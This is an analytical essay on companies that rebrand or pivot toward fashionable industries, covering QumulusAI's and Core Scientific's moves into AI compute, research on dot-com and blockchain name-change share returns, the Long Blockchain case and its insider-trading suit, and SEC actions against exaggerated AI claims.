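QumulusAI, the Georgia company that leases servers from Smartbird, grew out of two firms founded in 2019, one that built data centre assets and one that provided blockchain services. They merged in 2022, and the combined company bought a GPU rental business in April 2025. Cryptocurrency work fell from 57% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 16% a year later.

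In August 2026, QumulusAI (2026) reported $282.5 million in signed contracts and $6.7 million in revenue for the second quarter. On the results call, chief executive Michael Maniscalco called closing the gap "the entire operating challenge of the business" (QumulusAI, 2026).

Part of the gap arises because the contract total covers several years and the revenue figure covers one quarter. The contracts last 2.2 years on average, so $282.5 million comes to roughly $128 million a year, or $32 million a quarter, if they all run at once. The company's site figures also give $128 million a year, since it has leased 8 MW of capacity and each megawatt in use earns about $16 million a year. GPU rental brought in $5.6 million in the second quarter, so it would have to grow almost sixfold to reach that rate.

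Before QumulusAI can record revenue from a contract, it has to find a building with enough power and cooling, which Maniscalco called the largest constraint on growth. It then has to pay for the GPUs, install them and connect them. Once they are ready, the customer starts paying and QumulusAI can record revenue month by month. A three-year contract worth $3.6 million would add nothing to revenue until that point, then $300,000 each quarter.

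QumulusAI's customers often pay part of the price in advance, between 10% and 35% on large contracts. The cash helps to buy the equipment, but it doesn't count as revenue until QumulusAI provides the service. This is how the company could generate $22.3 million in operating cash flow in the first half of the year on revenue of only $10.1 million. CoreWeave does the same on a far larger scale, with $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

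QumulusAI's figures range from a forecast to money it has earned:

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast ARR for the end of 2026 | $300 million a year | Signed contracts, reservations, expected renewals and expected new contracts |
| Signed contract value | $282.5 million | All 40 contracts, over their full length |
| Remaining performance obligations | $173.1 million | Work still owed on direct customer contracts signed by 30 June |
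| Deferred revenue | $30.5 million | Advance payments for service not yet provided |
| Second-quarter revenue | $6.7 million | Service provided from April to June, including cryptocurrency work |

There were good reasons in August to expect revenue to rise quickly. The company had increased its fleet from 952 GPUs to 3,088 during the second quarter, and customers had taken all 8 MW. It had also ordered and financed the remaining equipment for that space and expected to have everything running by the end of the year.

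The $300 million forecast was less secure. It assumed 18 MW of capacity, nearly all of which would have to be in use at $16 million to $20 million per megawatt. By late August QumulusAI had found 3.75 MW of the additional 10 MW it needed, and Maniscalco declined to reaffirm the forecast. In July the company had also mentioned "a line of sight to 2.5 gigawatts" by the end of 2027, more than 300 times the 8 MW it had.

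Higher revenue may not bring a profit. QumulusAI reported a gross margin of 67%, but that excludes depreciation, which was $6.9 million, more than the quarter's revenue. The company finances most of its GPUs over three years, while its contracts last 2.2 years on average, so it will have to find new customers for some GPUs before it has paid for them. Maniscalco sees the short contracts as an advantage because GPU rental prices have been rising, but short contracts would be a disadvantage if prices fell.

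Only eight customers signed QumulusAI's 21 new contracts in the second quarter, and the quality of its customers is mixed. The trading firm DRW can pay from its own business, but much of the near-term growth comes from AI start-ups that have raised large sums of venture capital. Their ability to pay also matters to Smartbird, which receives its lease payments from QumulusAI.

Investors have become much less optimistic about the company. Its shares traded at $3.07 on 10 November, down 92% from their high of $38.00, and the whole company was worth about $103 million (Sanders, 2026, *QumulusAI (NASDAQ:QMLS) Announces Earnings Results*). A company can reasonably be worth less than its signed contracts, because chips, electricity, staff and interest will use up most of the money from those future sales.

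### Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining machines repeat one fixed calculation and can't run AI models. A miner that moves into AI has to remove the machines and rebuild much of the site. Miners can often switch off when electricity is expensive, so they manage with simple sheds and few backup systems. AI customers expect continuous power, strong cooling and fast network connections.

QumulusAI's experience suggests that power alone isn't enough. It holds long leases from its early bitcoin business on sites in Oklahoma and Texas with about 39 MW available, but it puts most of its new GPUs in space rented from other companies because that is quicker.

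Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, shows that a company can have an opportunistic motive and still build a substantial business. Miners' moves into AI invite suspicion because mining profits fall when bitcoin's price does, and because miners announced AI plans just as investors were rewarding such plans.

Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after bitcoin's price collapsed, electricity costs rose and its debts became unmanageable. It kept mining throughout and left bankruptcy in January 2024, with creditors exchanging part of their debt for shares. In March it leased data centre space in Austin to CoreWeave, which had once mined cryptocurrency itself. In June the two companies signed 12-year contracts for about 200 MW, which Core Scientific expected to bring in more than $3.5 billion. CoreWeave agreed to pay for converting the buildings and to recover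 some of the money later through lower payments.

By February 2025, further contracts had raised the total to about 590 MW and $10.2 billion over 12 years. That is around $1.4 million per megawatt each year, less than a tenth of what QumulusAI earns, mainly because CoreWeave brings its own GPUs. Core Scientific gives up most of the revenue but doesn't have to replace obsolete chips. At the same rate, Z Squared's 8 MW in Arkansas would earn less than $12 million a year, even if fully leased.

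Core Scientific also had to wait for its contracts to become revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, more than a year after the June deal, it earned $15.0 million from hosting AI equipment and $57.4 million from mining its own bitcoin. Spread evenly over 12 years, $10.2 billion would be more than $200 million a quarter.

Core Scientific's main weakness is that it depends on one customer, CoreWeave. If CoreWeave couldn't pay, Core Scientific would have to find new tenants for very large buildings, perhaps while other owners were also looking for tenants. CoreWeave clearly valued the sites. In July 2025 it agreed to buy the whole company for about $9 billion in its own shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October. An offer in shares is weaker evidence of the sites' value than one in cash, since CoreWeave's share price depended on enthusiasm for AI.

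Digi Power X, a smaller bitcoin miner formerly called Digihost, has a contract to house AI equipment at its site in Columbiana, Alabama. Digi Power X (2026) values the first phase at about $402 million over ten years, or $10 million a quarter once it is fully running. It values both phases at up to $1.07 billion, but the lower figure is safer to use. The company also reported that its AI revenue rose more than 400% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Such growth is common when a business starts from almost nothing, so the contract is better evidence of a new business than the percentage is.

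DarkHorse has a weaker claim to being an AI company than Digi Power X, which has signed a customer. DarkHorse (2026) reported about 100 MW of contracted power in the third quarter, half of it in operation and half at a site still under development. An AI customer might want that power, and DarkHorse may catch up, but its working business is still mining. During the quarter it finished installing Bitdeer mining machines at three sites, while its AI work consisted of engineering and preparing land for what it calls "superintelligence factories".

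### How many companies have done this

Nobody appears to have published a careful count of companies that moved into AI compute from other industries. Built In's count of neoclouds doesn't help much, because it includes companies that started in AI compute and leaves out some that only own buildings.

Counting these companies would require some awkward decisions. Lotus ordered GPU servers but still sold seasoning, and RUM Group still runs a video platform. Z Squared moved from one kind of computing to another, although it got its stock exchange listing from a drug developer. Name changes also make companies hard to follow, especially those that quietly drop their AI plans or are delisted.

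Well-known examples can mislead in both directions if nobody counts the rest. Allbirds became famous for its one-day jump in price, and Core Scientific for its recovery from bankruptcy. Suppose 40 companies announce a move into AI compute and the shares of four more than double. Newspapers will write mostly about those four, and readers may conclude that investors reward any company that mentions GPUs, although the other 36 announcements had much less effect. Someone who looks only at companies still renting out compute three years later will make the opposite mistake about the businesses and think that most conversions succeed. A fair test would be to list every announcement before looking at share prices, then follow all the companies, including those that disappear.

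## Dot-com name changes and what studies of them found

Finance researchers have used event studies to estimate the effect of name changes. By the late 1990s, when companies began adding ".com" to their names, there were about ten such studies of ordinary name changes. They give an idea of what a new name was worth when it had nothing to do with the internet.

### What an ordinary name change is worth

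Most of these studies found that a name change did very little for a company's share price. Bosch and Hirschey (1989) looked at 79 companies that changed their names between 1979 and 1986. Ji and Jiang put the average abnormal return in that study at 1.62% over the 21 days around the announcement, too small to distinguish from chance. The shares rose a little up to the day of the announcement and lost the gain over the next ten days.

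Karpoff and Rankine (1994) found an insignificant share-price gain of 0.4% over two days. *The Effect of a Corporate Name Change* (DeFanti, 2006), a review of this research, suggests that the result depended on whether the new name was a surprise. Shares gained 1.56% at 36 companies that announced a new name without other news and had not already mentioned it in a filing to shareholders. Shares gained 0.01% at another 88 companies that had mentioned the name beforehand.

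*The Wealth Effects of Proactive and Reactive Corporate Name Change Strategies* (Aaby, Zwirlein and Borstadt, 1993), a larger study, suggests that a complete change of name can matter. It covered 151 companies on the two main American exchanges of the time, excluding name changes that followed a merger and companies that made other news within ten days of the announcement. The 92 companies that only modified their names, as when Bic Pen became Bic, gained nothing over 21 days, while the 59 that replaced their names completely gained 3.2%.

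Aaby and colleagues suggest that investors treated a complete name change as a sign of commitment to a new strategy because it is expensive. Exxon, for example, spent $200 million replacing the name Esso. This reasoning comes from signalling theory in economics, in which an action is a believable sign of quality only if it would cost a bad company more than a good one. Adding ".com" to a name costs about the same small amount whether or not a company has an internet business, so under this theory investors should learn almost nothing from it.

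Ferris (1988) studied an earlier fashion for technical-sounding names, looking at companies that adopted endings such as "onics" or "ix" between 1983 and 1985. DeFanti reports that those whose earnings per share later rose had gained 8.9% over the five days around the announcement, while those whose earnings later fell had lost 5.8%. If that result is reliable, investors already had some idea which companies were doing well and were not responding to the name alone.

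In *The impact of name changes on company value*, a study of British companies, Mase (2009) sums up the American research as showing that name changes have little effect, "except for a small sample of Dot Com companies".

### Adding ".com"

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that switched to internet names in 1998 and 1999. The average abnormal return was 53% over the five trading days around the announcement and 74% over ten days. Even the complete name changes in the study by Aaby and colleagues had brought only 3.2% over a period twice as long.

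The effect was also similar however much internet business a company had. "A mere association with the Internet seems enough", Cooper and colleagues concluded.

This is the paper's best evidence that investors were responding to a label. If a furniture chain with no website becomes Sofas.com, an investor might reasonably infer that it plans to sell online, and pay more for the shares. But if a company that already sells everything online adds ".com", investors learn nothing about the business that they couldn't already have known, so an efficient market should hardly respond. Price rises at companies already on the internet are therefore at least as hard to explain by the theory that new names gave investors information as price rises at companies that were not.

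The groups' gains may have been less similar than they appear, though. Returns on small companies vary widely, and dividing 95 companies by their involvement with the internet leaves few in each group. One group could easily have gained 20 or 30 percentage points more than another without the difference being statistically significant.

Cooper and colleagues also found no fall in the weeks after the announcement, so they described the gain as "large and permanent". In most event studies, the lack of a fall would be good evidence that the gain reflected something real, because a price that jumps on a misunderstanding usually drops back once investors have had time to think.

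The argument is weaker here because the companies changed their names in 1998 and 1999, before internet shares began to collapse in the spring of 2000. Until then, most investors had little reason to reconsider what an internet company was worth. If they were overpaying for the whole industry, a company that joined it by changing its name would be overpriced too, and would stay that way for as long as the others did. If the 74% is treated as an ordinary return, a share that rose from $10 to $17.40 would lose the entire gain by falling 43%. Internet shares as a group fell much further in the crash.

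The result rules out a burst of excitement that faded within days. The gains lasted longer than Allbirds' did, which could mean that the dot-com companies had more substance, or just that the boom around them had longer to run.

### A much smaller estimate

*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) studied 114 companies that added ".com" to their names between 1995 and 1999. It also found that their shares rose and trading increased, but the average abnormal return was only 2.7% over three days, according to DeFanti.

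Two extra days can't explain the difference between 2.7% and 53%. The period probably explains some of it, since Lee's sample begins in 1995, when investors were less excited about the internet. The samples may also have included different numbers of tiny companies, whose shares can double in a day and pull up an average. It would be unwise to quote 74% as a typical company's gain from a dot-com name. Lee's estimate is not very far above the 0.9% over two days that Aaby and colleagues found for ordinary complete name changes.

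Lee found that companies that combined a name change with other strategic moves gained significantly more than those that only changed their names. So investors did pay some attention to what a company was doing, and name changes alone can't explain all of the gains.

The internet's part in the extra gain is harder to determine. DeFanti objects that some companies in the strategic group released other important news on the same day as their name changes or just before. When Boraxx Technologies became QuadXSports.com, it also announced a change of control and a stock split. Alpha Microsystems published its earnings along with its new name, AlphaServ.com. Bridgeport Communications completed an acquisition four days before it became WealthHound.com.

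A better comparison would include companies that made the same business changes but kept their old names. If shares rose 5% when companies opened online shops under their old names, and 12% when they also added ".com", the name would account for 7 percentage points. Comparing only companies that changed their names can show that investors valued the other news, but not how much the name added.

### Taking ".com" off again

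The software seller Egghead was the first company to add "dot-com" to its name, according to *When Good Names Go Bad* (2004), a study of how respectable symbols lose their standing. In *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*, Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) examined 250 companies that added or removed the suffix between 1998 and 2001. They found that additions became rare after the dot-com crash and removals became common.

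The table gives the average abnormal returns for some of these companies, as DeFanti reports them. A major change is one that makes the old name hard to recognise. Figures with an asterisk are not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them.

| Name change | Period | Companies | Around the announcement | 61 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added ".com", major change | August 1999 to February 2000 | 36 | +26% (5 days) | +108.8% |
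| Added ".com", minor change | August 1999 to February 2000 | 7 | +10.5%* (5 days) | +68.7% |
| Added ".com" | After September 2000 | 5 | +10.5%* (5 days) | +40.7%* |
| Removed ".com" | Before February 2000 | 6 | +6.8%* (2 days) | +10.6%* |
| Removed ".com", major change | After February 2000 | 39 | +13.8% (2 days) | +64% |
| Removed ".com", minor change | After February 2000 | 22 | +0.2%* (2 days) | – |

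*Name Changes*, a summary by Rau, who co-wrote this research, puts the effect of removing ".com" at 64%. He takes it as further evidence that appearances influence investors and that managers time their actions to exploit this. It seems odd that investors would reward some companies for adding ".com" in 1999 and others for dropping it in 2001.

But the 64% matches the result for the 39 companies that made a major change. The 22 that made a minor one, such as shortening a name like Sofas.com to Sofas, gained almost nothing around the announcement. If the .com ending itself had been driving investors away, removing it should have helped these companies too.

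A name like Sofas may still have reminded people of the dot-com company, so that only a completely new name removed the association. That would be a label effect. Alternatively, companies with completely new names may more often have been changing their business too, and investors may have been responding to the new plans. Ordinary name changes from the 1970s and 1980s followed the same pattern, with gains for complete changes and none for partial ones, and those can be explained without reference to the internet.

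Most of the 64% also arose outside the two days when investors learned of the new name. The 61-day period runs from six weeks before the announcement to six weeks after it. In that time, a struggling company could, for example, get a new loan or have a better quarter, and a company that has just been rescued may be more likely to choose a new name.

Companies that added ".com" in late 1999 and early 2000 did so while internet shares were rising much faster than the rest of the market. An internet company that kept its old name would also have shown a large abnormal return over 61 days unless the researcher compared it with other internet companies. The 26% return over five days is therefore a better guide to the effect of the name change than the 108.8% return over 61 days.

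Even the shorter figures are imprecise. DeFanti gives a t-statistic for each average, which is the average divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved it:

standard error = average return / t

For the 36 companies in the top row, t is 2.41, so the standard error is 26 / 2.41, or about 11 percentage points. The true average probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, between roughly 4% and 48%. For the 39 major removals, the same calculation gives a range from about 2% to 26%.

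For the five companies that added ".com" after September 2000, the t-statistic is only 0.44 and the range runs from a loss of 37% to a gain of 58%. Investors may well have stopped rewarding dot-com names by then, but five companies are too few to show it. The small number of managers who tried the change is better evidence that investors had stopped.

### Other explanations

Investors can only buy shares they have noticed, and a new name draws the attention of people who had never heard of the company. Lee's finding that trading increased fits this explanation, but it also fits most others, because people trade more after real news too.

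Attention alone can't explain the size of the effect, because ordinary name changes also attract attention and barely move prices. The attention has to come from people who already want to buy that type of stock. A study by Bae and Wang (2012), summarised by Ji and Jiang, supports this explanation. During China's stock market boom in 2007, Chinese companies listed in the United States did better if they had "China" in their names. Bae and Wang tested other explanations, such as differences in risk and in how easily the shares traded, and concluded that increased investor attention had pushed up the prices.

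This case is useful because it doesn't depend on a company announcing a new name. News released on the same day makes Lee's results hard to interpret, but it can't explain this case. Companies with different kinds of names may also have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would have been worth so much more in a boom.

A shortage of tradable shares and the difficulty of selling short probably made the dot-com gains larger, in line with the model by Hong and colleagues. But a company with few tradable shares before its name change still had few afterwards, so something else must have increased demand for the shares that week.

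Limits on short selling also do less to explain the share price gains after companies removed ".com" from their names, because such limits can keep prices too high but not too low. If investors had marked down good companies after the crash because of their dot-com names, anyone who noticed could have bought the shares. The gains would then mean either that few people had been willing to buy or that the companies had improved.

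Researchers can study labels in mutual funds without most of these complications. A mutual fund pools its investors' money and normally creates new shares for anyone who wants to buy, at a price based on the value of its holdings. Because the supply of shares is not fixed, enthusiasm for the fund does not raise its price directly. Researchers can measure demand by the money that comes in.

Rau describes a study of funds that changed their names to match whichever investment style was doing well, or to drop one that was doing badly. In the year before the change, about 5% more money left these funds than expected. In the year after, they received excess inflows of about 30%, although their performance did not improve. Espenlaub, Haq and Khurshed (2017) later found that money flowed into renamed funds even though their managers had not changed the holdings.

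This is stronger evidence that a name alone can attract buyers than anything in the dot-com studies, because the researchers could compare each fund's name with its holdings. It doesn't show that a name can add 74% to a company's value, since the people who choose funds by name may not be the people who set share prices. But it makes it much more plausible that some investors bought dot-com shares in 1999 because of the companies' names.

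The gains are also hard to interpret because companies choose whether and when to change their names. A manager whose shares are already rising on talk of an internet plan has a good reason to add ".com", and the rise may continue for the same reasons it began. One who expects investors to dismiss the change will probably keep the old name. The average gain therefore comes from companies that expected to benefit, and a company picked at random might have gained much less.

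Selection matters even more for companies that changed their names twice. Techdirt's *New Names Good For Dot-Coms* (2002) reported that companies that had added ".com" and later removed it had done best of all, and presented this as a sign of "how irrational investors are". But a company had to survive the crash to remove the ending, so a comparison limited to companies that made both changes leaves out the dot-coms that went bankrupt in 2000, including many of the worst investments of the period.

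## Blockchain name changes and the response of regulators

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, so no single bank or company has to keep it. Bitcoin, a digital currency, depends on one. Bitcoin's price rose from about $900 in January 2017 to more than $19,500 that December, and small listed companies began adding "blockchain" or "crypto" to their names, as others had done with ".com" in 1999. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues give some of the odder examples in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*. Croe, which had sold fitness clothing to women, became The Crypto Company, and Rich Cigars became Intercontinental Technology.

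### An iced-tea company without a blockchain

On 21 December 2017, Long Island Iced Tea Corp. (2017) announced that it would rename itself Long Blockchain Corp., shift its "primary corporate focus" to blockchain technology and keep its drinks business as a subsidiary. The company was in early talks with a blockchain software developer, a London currency-trading firm and a platform for automated contracts, but said it had no agreement with any of them and might never reach one.

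At the end of the same announcement, however, the company described itself as "now focused on developing and investing in globally scalable blockchain technology solutions". A careful reader could see that it had no such solutions, but many buyers cared less about whether the blockchain plans were real than about the rise in share price that followed each announcement. According to Fortune's *Companies' Stocks Are Skyrocketing When They Pivot to Blockchain* (2018), experienced day traders bought shares like these to profit from that rise, and their buying drew in high-frequency traders and computer programs.

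The drinks business lost $3.9 million on sales of $1.6 million in the third quarter of 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Bubble?*. The company had been funding itself by borrowing and selling shares, and it cancelled a planned share sale when it announced the new name.

### How far the shares rose

Reports of the shares' rise on the first day range from about 180% to 500%, mostly because they use prices from different times of day and partly because of careless arithmetic. The shares had closed at $2.44 the day before.

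| Reported rise | Price | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 180% or more | $6.91 | Rise to the closing price |
| 289%, or "almost 300%" | $9.49 | Rise to the day's high in regular trading |
| 388% | $9.49 | Probably the day's high as a percentage of the old price |
| 432% | About $13 | Rise before the market opened |
| 500%, or "six-fold" | About $14.60, if correct | An early report that gave no price |

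The 388% comes from the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) in a later insider-trading case. Since $9.49 is 389% of $2.44, the SEC seems to have given the new price as a percentage of the old one instead of the increase, which was 289%. The 432% in Business Insider's *The Long Island Iced Tea company said it's pivoting to blockchain* (2017) is correct, but it describes trading before the opening bell, when few people buy or sell.

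The 183% rise to the closing price is the figure to compare with other companies. Allbirds rose 582% on the same measure, more than three times as much.

Fortune (2018) put the company's market value after the announcement at up to $67.4 million. At $6.91 a share, that implies about 9.75 million shares, which were worth about $24 million at the old price. The company's value had therefore nearly tripled, although Fortune said it had nearly doubled. Bloomberg reported that more than 15 million shares changed hands that day, against a daily average of about 170,000. That is about one and a half times the total number of shares, so many traders must have held theirs for only minutes or hours.

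### Removal from Nasdaq

The jump also helped the company stay on the exchange for a while. Nasdaq required it to keep a market value of at least $35 million, and it had fallen short before the announcement. Newsday reports that in February 2018 Nasdaq's staff told the company that its statements about blockchain had enabled it to "regain compliance" with this rule. They accused it of "public statements designed to mislead investors" and decided to delist it. The company strongly disagreed and appealed.

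According to CoinDesk's *Long Blockchain Is At Risk for Exchange Removal Again* (2018), Nasdaq acted under Rule 5101, which gives it broad discretion to remove a company, even one that meets every numerical standard, if it believes investors need protection. By then Long Blockchain was also failing a numerical standard, because its market value had been below $35 million almost every day since 26 January.

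Nasdaq confirmed its decision in April. Long Blockchain's shares fell 37% to $1.10 on 11 April, when the company announced the news, and Nasdaq suspended trading in them the next day. *Here's Why Long Blockchain Is Tanking Amid the Bitcoin Carnage of 2018* (Shen, 2018) reported that the company was then worth $7.4 million on the less regulated over-the-counter market.

Delisting probably kept some new buyers away, but it came too late for people who had bought in December. A shareholder who paid the closing price on the day of the announcement had lost 75% before the final decision became public. The decision then caused further losses for the remaining shareholders, because shares are harder to sell after they leave a major exchange.

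Over the next three years the company went through several chief executives and plans. According to Newsday, it proposed to buy computers for mining bitcoin, and later to merge with a seller of promotional products, but did neither. It still owned the drinks business in February 2021, when the SEC revoked the registration of its shares, which barred brokers from trading them.

The SEC found that Long Blockchain Corp's blockchain business "never became operational", but it revoked the registration of the company's securities because the company had not filed required reports. *SEC revokes registration of Long Blockchain Corp securities* (FX News Group, 2021) explains that the company had filed no annual report for any year after 2017 and no quarterly report for any period after September 2018. The same filing rule would have applied if the company had kept its old name and continued as an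 iced-tea business.

Bitcoin traded at about $46,000 that week, more than twice its 2017 peak. Long Blockchain had picked an industry whose main asset rose greatly in value, but the company never entered that industry.

### The insider-trading case

In July 2021 the SEC sued three men for using advance knowledge of the announcement. It alleged that Eric Watson, the controlling shareholder, told a friend and broker, Oliver-Barret Lindsay, about the plan and gave him a draft of the press release, despite having signed a confidentiality agreement (SEC, 2021). The day before the announcement, Lindsay allegedly passed the news to another friend, Gannon Giguiere, who bought 35,000 shares within hours. Giguiere sold them less than two hours after the company published the news and made $162,500.

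That is a profit of $4.64 a share. If Giguiere paid about $2.44, the average selling price was about $7, close to the day's closing price. Anyone who bought those shares and kept them until April would have lost more than four-fifths of their money.

Giguiere settled in December 2023 and agreed to pay a penalty of $325,000, twice the alleged profit, and Lindsay settled the following September for $75,000, according to the SEC (2024). Neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Watson contested the claim, but a federal court in New York refused to dismiss it in June 2025, the SEC (2025) announced. The ruling means that the allegations would amount to insider trading if the SEC can prove them. Watson denied wrongdoing that August (Caswell, 2025).

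Trading on advance news of the blockchain plan would have been illegal even if the company had gone on to build a successful business, so the SEC did not need to show that the plan was a sham.

### What happened after other announcements

Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin studied how investors responded to companies' first mention of blockchain in a Form 8-K, which American companies use to report important events. They searched all such filings from January 2009 to June 2018 and found 736 that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. These came from 224 companies, of which 82 had enough data to study.

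*Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) sorts the companies by what each had disclosed at the time. "Speculative" companies had no track record in blockchain or serious commitment to it, and often mentioned only a vague plan. "Existing" companies reported something more solid, such as a product or an acquisition. Because the sorting did not depend on later performance, hindsight can't explain the differences between the groups.

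Shares in the speculative companies rose strongly around the filing and then lost most of the gain within about a month. Shares in the existing companies barely moved. *Riding the blockchain mania* (2019) measures the first reaction over seven days and the reversal over the next 30.

This suggests that investors overpaid for vague plans, at least briefly. It does not mean that they disliked real blockchain businesses, because they may already have known about those projects and learned little from the filings.

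Managers also seem to have timed their filings deliberately. Cheng and colleagues found that speculative companies drove the surge in filings after January 2017 and that share prices reacted more when bitcoin was doing well. Afterwards, shares in both groups tended to move with bitcoin, but the speculative companies' shares moved with it less. People who bought those shares to profit from bitcoin therefore got less exposure to it than they would have from companies already in the business.

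Typical gains were far smaller than Long Blockchain's. *I am a blockchain too* (Cahill and colleagues) examined 713 announcements from around the world and found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day of the announcement. Returns were higher for American companies, small companies and speculative announcements, and in late 2017 and early 2018. Long Blockchain fitted all of these descriptions. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2019) found an initial gain of about 13% when companies first revealed an investment in blockchain, followed by reversals over three months.

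These samples all include events other than name changes. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) examines companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. The companies' abnormal returns stayed positive for two months after the change and turned negative at five months.

Akyildirim and colleagues compared 31 companies that took blockchain or cryptocurrency names between 2015 and 2019 with 51 that took ordinary new names. The blockchain group had an average cumulative abnormal return of 32.1% after one trading day, 5.0% after 20 days and 0.8% after six months. The other group averaged 5.5% after one day and almost nothing after 20. Someone who bought shares in a typical company in the blockchain group at the end of the first day would have lost about a fifth of their money, relative to the market, over the next 19 trading days.

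The researchers call the gain persistent because it was still above zero after six months. That seems generous, since these shares often moved by several per cent in a day, which makes a gain of 0.8% over six months hardly distinguishable from zero. In a separate test, they found that no company still had a statistically significant gain beyond the first quarter.

Even the 32% may overstate what a company could expect to gain from a new name. The researchers excluded very small companies by requiring a market value above $50 million during the period they studied. Long Blockchain, one of the cases they discuss, was worth about $24 million before its announcement and passed $50 million only because its shares jumped. If other companies could qualify in the same way, the sample leaves out similar companies whose shares never moved after their announcements.

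Akyildirim and colleagues found that net income fell in the quarter after a blockchain name change but not after an ordinary one. They suggest that customers and lenders avoided companies that had entered a speculative business. It is also possible that managers chose these names when they already expected bad results. Two of the companies later removed "blockchain" from their names. One of them, Fortress Blockchain, became Fortress Technologies about eight months after announcing its blockchain name.

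### Why these gains faded sooner than the dot-com gains

Cooper and colleagues found no fall in share prices in the weeks after companies added ".com" to their names, whereas companies that adopted blockchain names lost most of their gains within weeks or a few months. Perhaps investors had learned from the dot-com crash, or could more easily find out online that a company had nothing to sell.

Timing could produce the same difference, because the dot-com companies changed their names before internet shares collapsed. Blockchain filings rose most sharply in the last quarter of 2017. Bitcoin peaked that December and had fallen to about $8,000 by April 2018. An event study removes stock market movements but not bitcoin's, so a company whose shares fell along with bitcoin would appear to have lost its gain from the announcement.

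The fall in bitcoin does not seem to have been the only reason the gains shrank. Companies that changed their names in 2017 gained 52.6% on the first day, but their cumulative gain had fallen to 8.8% after ten trading days, even though bitcoin rose for most of the year. The evidence is thin, because there were only 11 of these companies and the December name changes coincided with bitcoin's fall.

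A better test would compare each renamed company with a group of established bitcoin businesses over the same days. An equal fall would mean that the whole industry had lost value, while a larger fall by the renamed company would probably mean that investors had changed their minds about it. Cheng and colleagues come close to this test with their group of existing companies, but speculative companies made most of the filings during the boom, so the two groups often filed under different market conditions.

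### Riot Blockchain

In 2017, Riot Blockchain looked about as unlikely a blockchain company as Long Blockchain. As Bioptix, it had worked on veterinary products and disease tests. According to MoneyWeek's *What's in a name?*, its shares rose to around $8 after the name change and to more than $40 by the end of the year.

Riot did invest in a cryptocurrency exchange in September 2017, and two months later it bought a company with bitcoin-mining equipment. But Akyildirim and colleagues note that it paid more than $11 million for equipment reportedly worth about $2 million. They also describe how Riot postponed annual meetings at the last minute, insiders sold shares soon after the name change, and the company issued new shares to large investors on favourable terms. The SEC investigated Riot and closed the case in early 2020 without recommending action.

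In 2021 Riot bought Whinstone, the owner of a huge mining site in Rockdale, Texas, and became one of the largest bitcoin miners in the United States. It has since dropped "Blockchain" from its name and begun developing some of its Texas sites as AI data centres.

A company's old business is therefore weak evidence about its new one. Riot's experience with animal medicine was no help in mining bitcoin, but a company with money can hire engineers and buy sites. In late 2017, Riot's purchase of mining equipment was better evidence about its new business than anything in its past, even though it had overpaid. Long Blockchain had made no comparable purchase.

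Sceptics underestimated Riot, which later succeeded, but they were right that its shares were overpriced at the peak. The price fell below $2 in 2018 and did not return to $40 until 2021, after bitcoin had risen to new records.

Riot's success was also unusual. Cheng and colleagues warned in 2019 that few companies had developed successful blockchain projects.

### What the law forbids and allows

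American law allows a company to pursue a plan that will almost certainly fail, as long as it describes the plan honestly. In Delaware, where Long Blockchain and many other listed companies are incorporated, a board can normally change the company's name without a shareholder vote, but it needs one to sell all or nearly all of the company's assets.

The main federal limit on what a renamed company can tell investors is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule forbids false statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and statements that mislead because they leave out such facts. The SEC must normally show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.

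A mattress maker can legally announce that it hopes to rent out GPUs but has no chips or customers. If it says that a customer has signed a $20 million contract when they have only talked, it has made a false statement. If the contract exists but the customer can cancel it at any time without paying, announcing the $20 million without disclosing those terms may be a half-truth.

Investors who sue over a failed forecast will usually lose if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Long Island Iced Tea Corp. invoked this legal protection for forecasts at the end of its announcement. The protection doesn't cover false statements about present facts or apply to cases brought by the SEC.

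The same federal law forbids insider trading and market manipulation. In a pump and dump, a common form of manipulation, people buy a cheap share, promote it with misleading claims and sell it to those who believe the claims. The promoted company may or may not have a real business.

Even after an honest announcement, a company or its insiders can get into trouble by selling shares improperly. In January 2018 Jay Clayton, then chairman of the SEC, warned about companies with no real record in blockchain that changed their names and immediately sold securities without telling investors enough. In April the SEC charged people connected with Longfin, another company that had moved into cryptocurrency, with illegally selling restricted shares to the public. Shen reported that Nasdaq had halted trading in Longfin, which left ordinary shareholders unable to sell.

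Stock exchanges' own rules can be stricter for a conversion with more substance. After a reverse merger, a Nasdaq company must qualify for listing again as if it were new. A company that only announces a plan to buy GPUs does not have to requalify, although investors have much less to examine. Nasdaq can still use its discretion under Rule 5101, but it took nearly two months to begin removing Long Blockchain under that rule and another two to finish.

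Nasdaq also generally requires a shareholder vote before a company privately sells new shares below the market price if they equal 20% or more of its existing shares. This is probably why Allbirds needed its shareholders' approval before the investor could convert its notes. The vote gives shareholders some control over dilution but is a weak check on the business plan, because they may have little choice if the company has no other source of money.

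### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has applied the same principles to AI. In March 2024 it settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had claimed to choose investments with an AI system that used its clients' data, but it had not built such a system.

Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants, settled with the SEC in January 2025. The SEC found that Presto had at first failed to disclose that the system ran on another company's technology. Presto later claimed that its own version removed the need for human order-takers, although people still had to help with most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on a struggling listed company, and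 they may be the people it misled.

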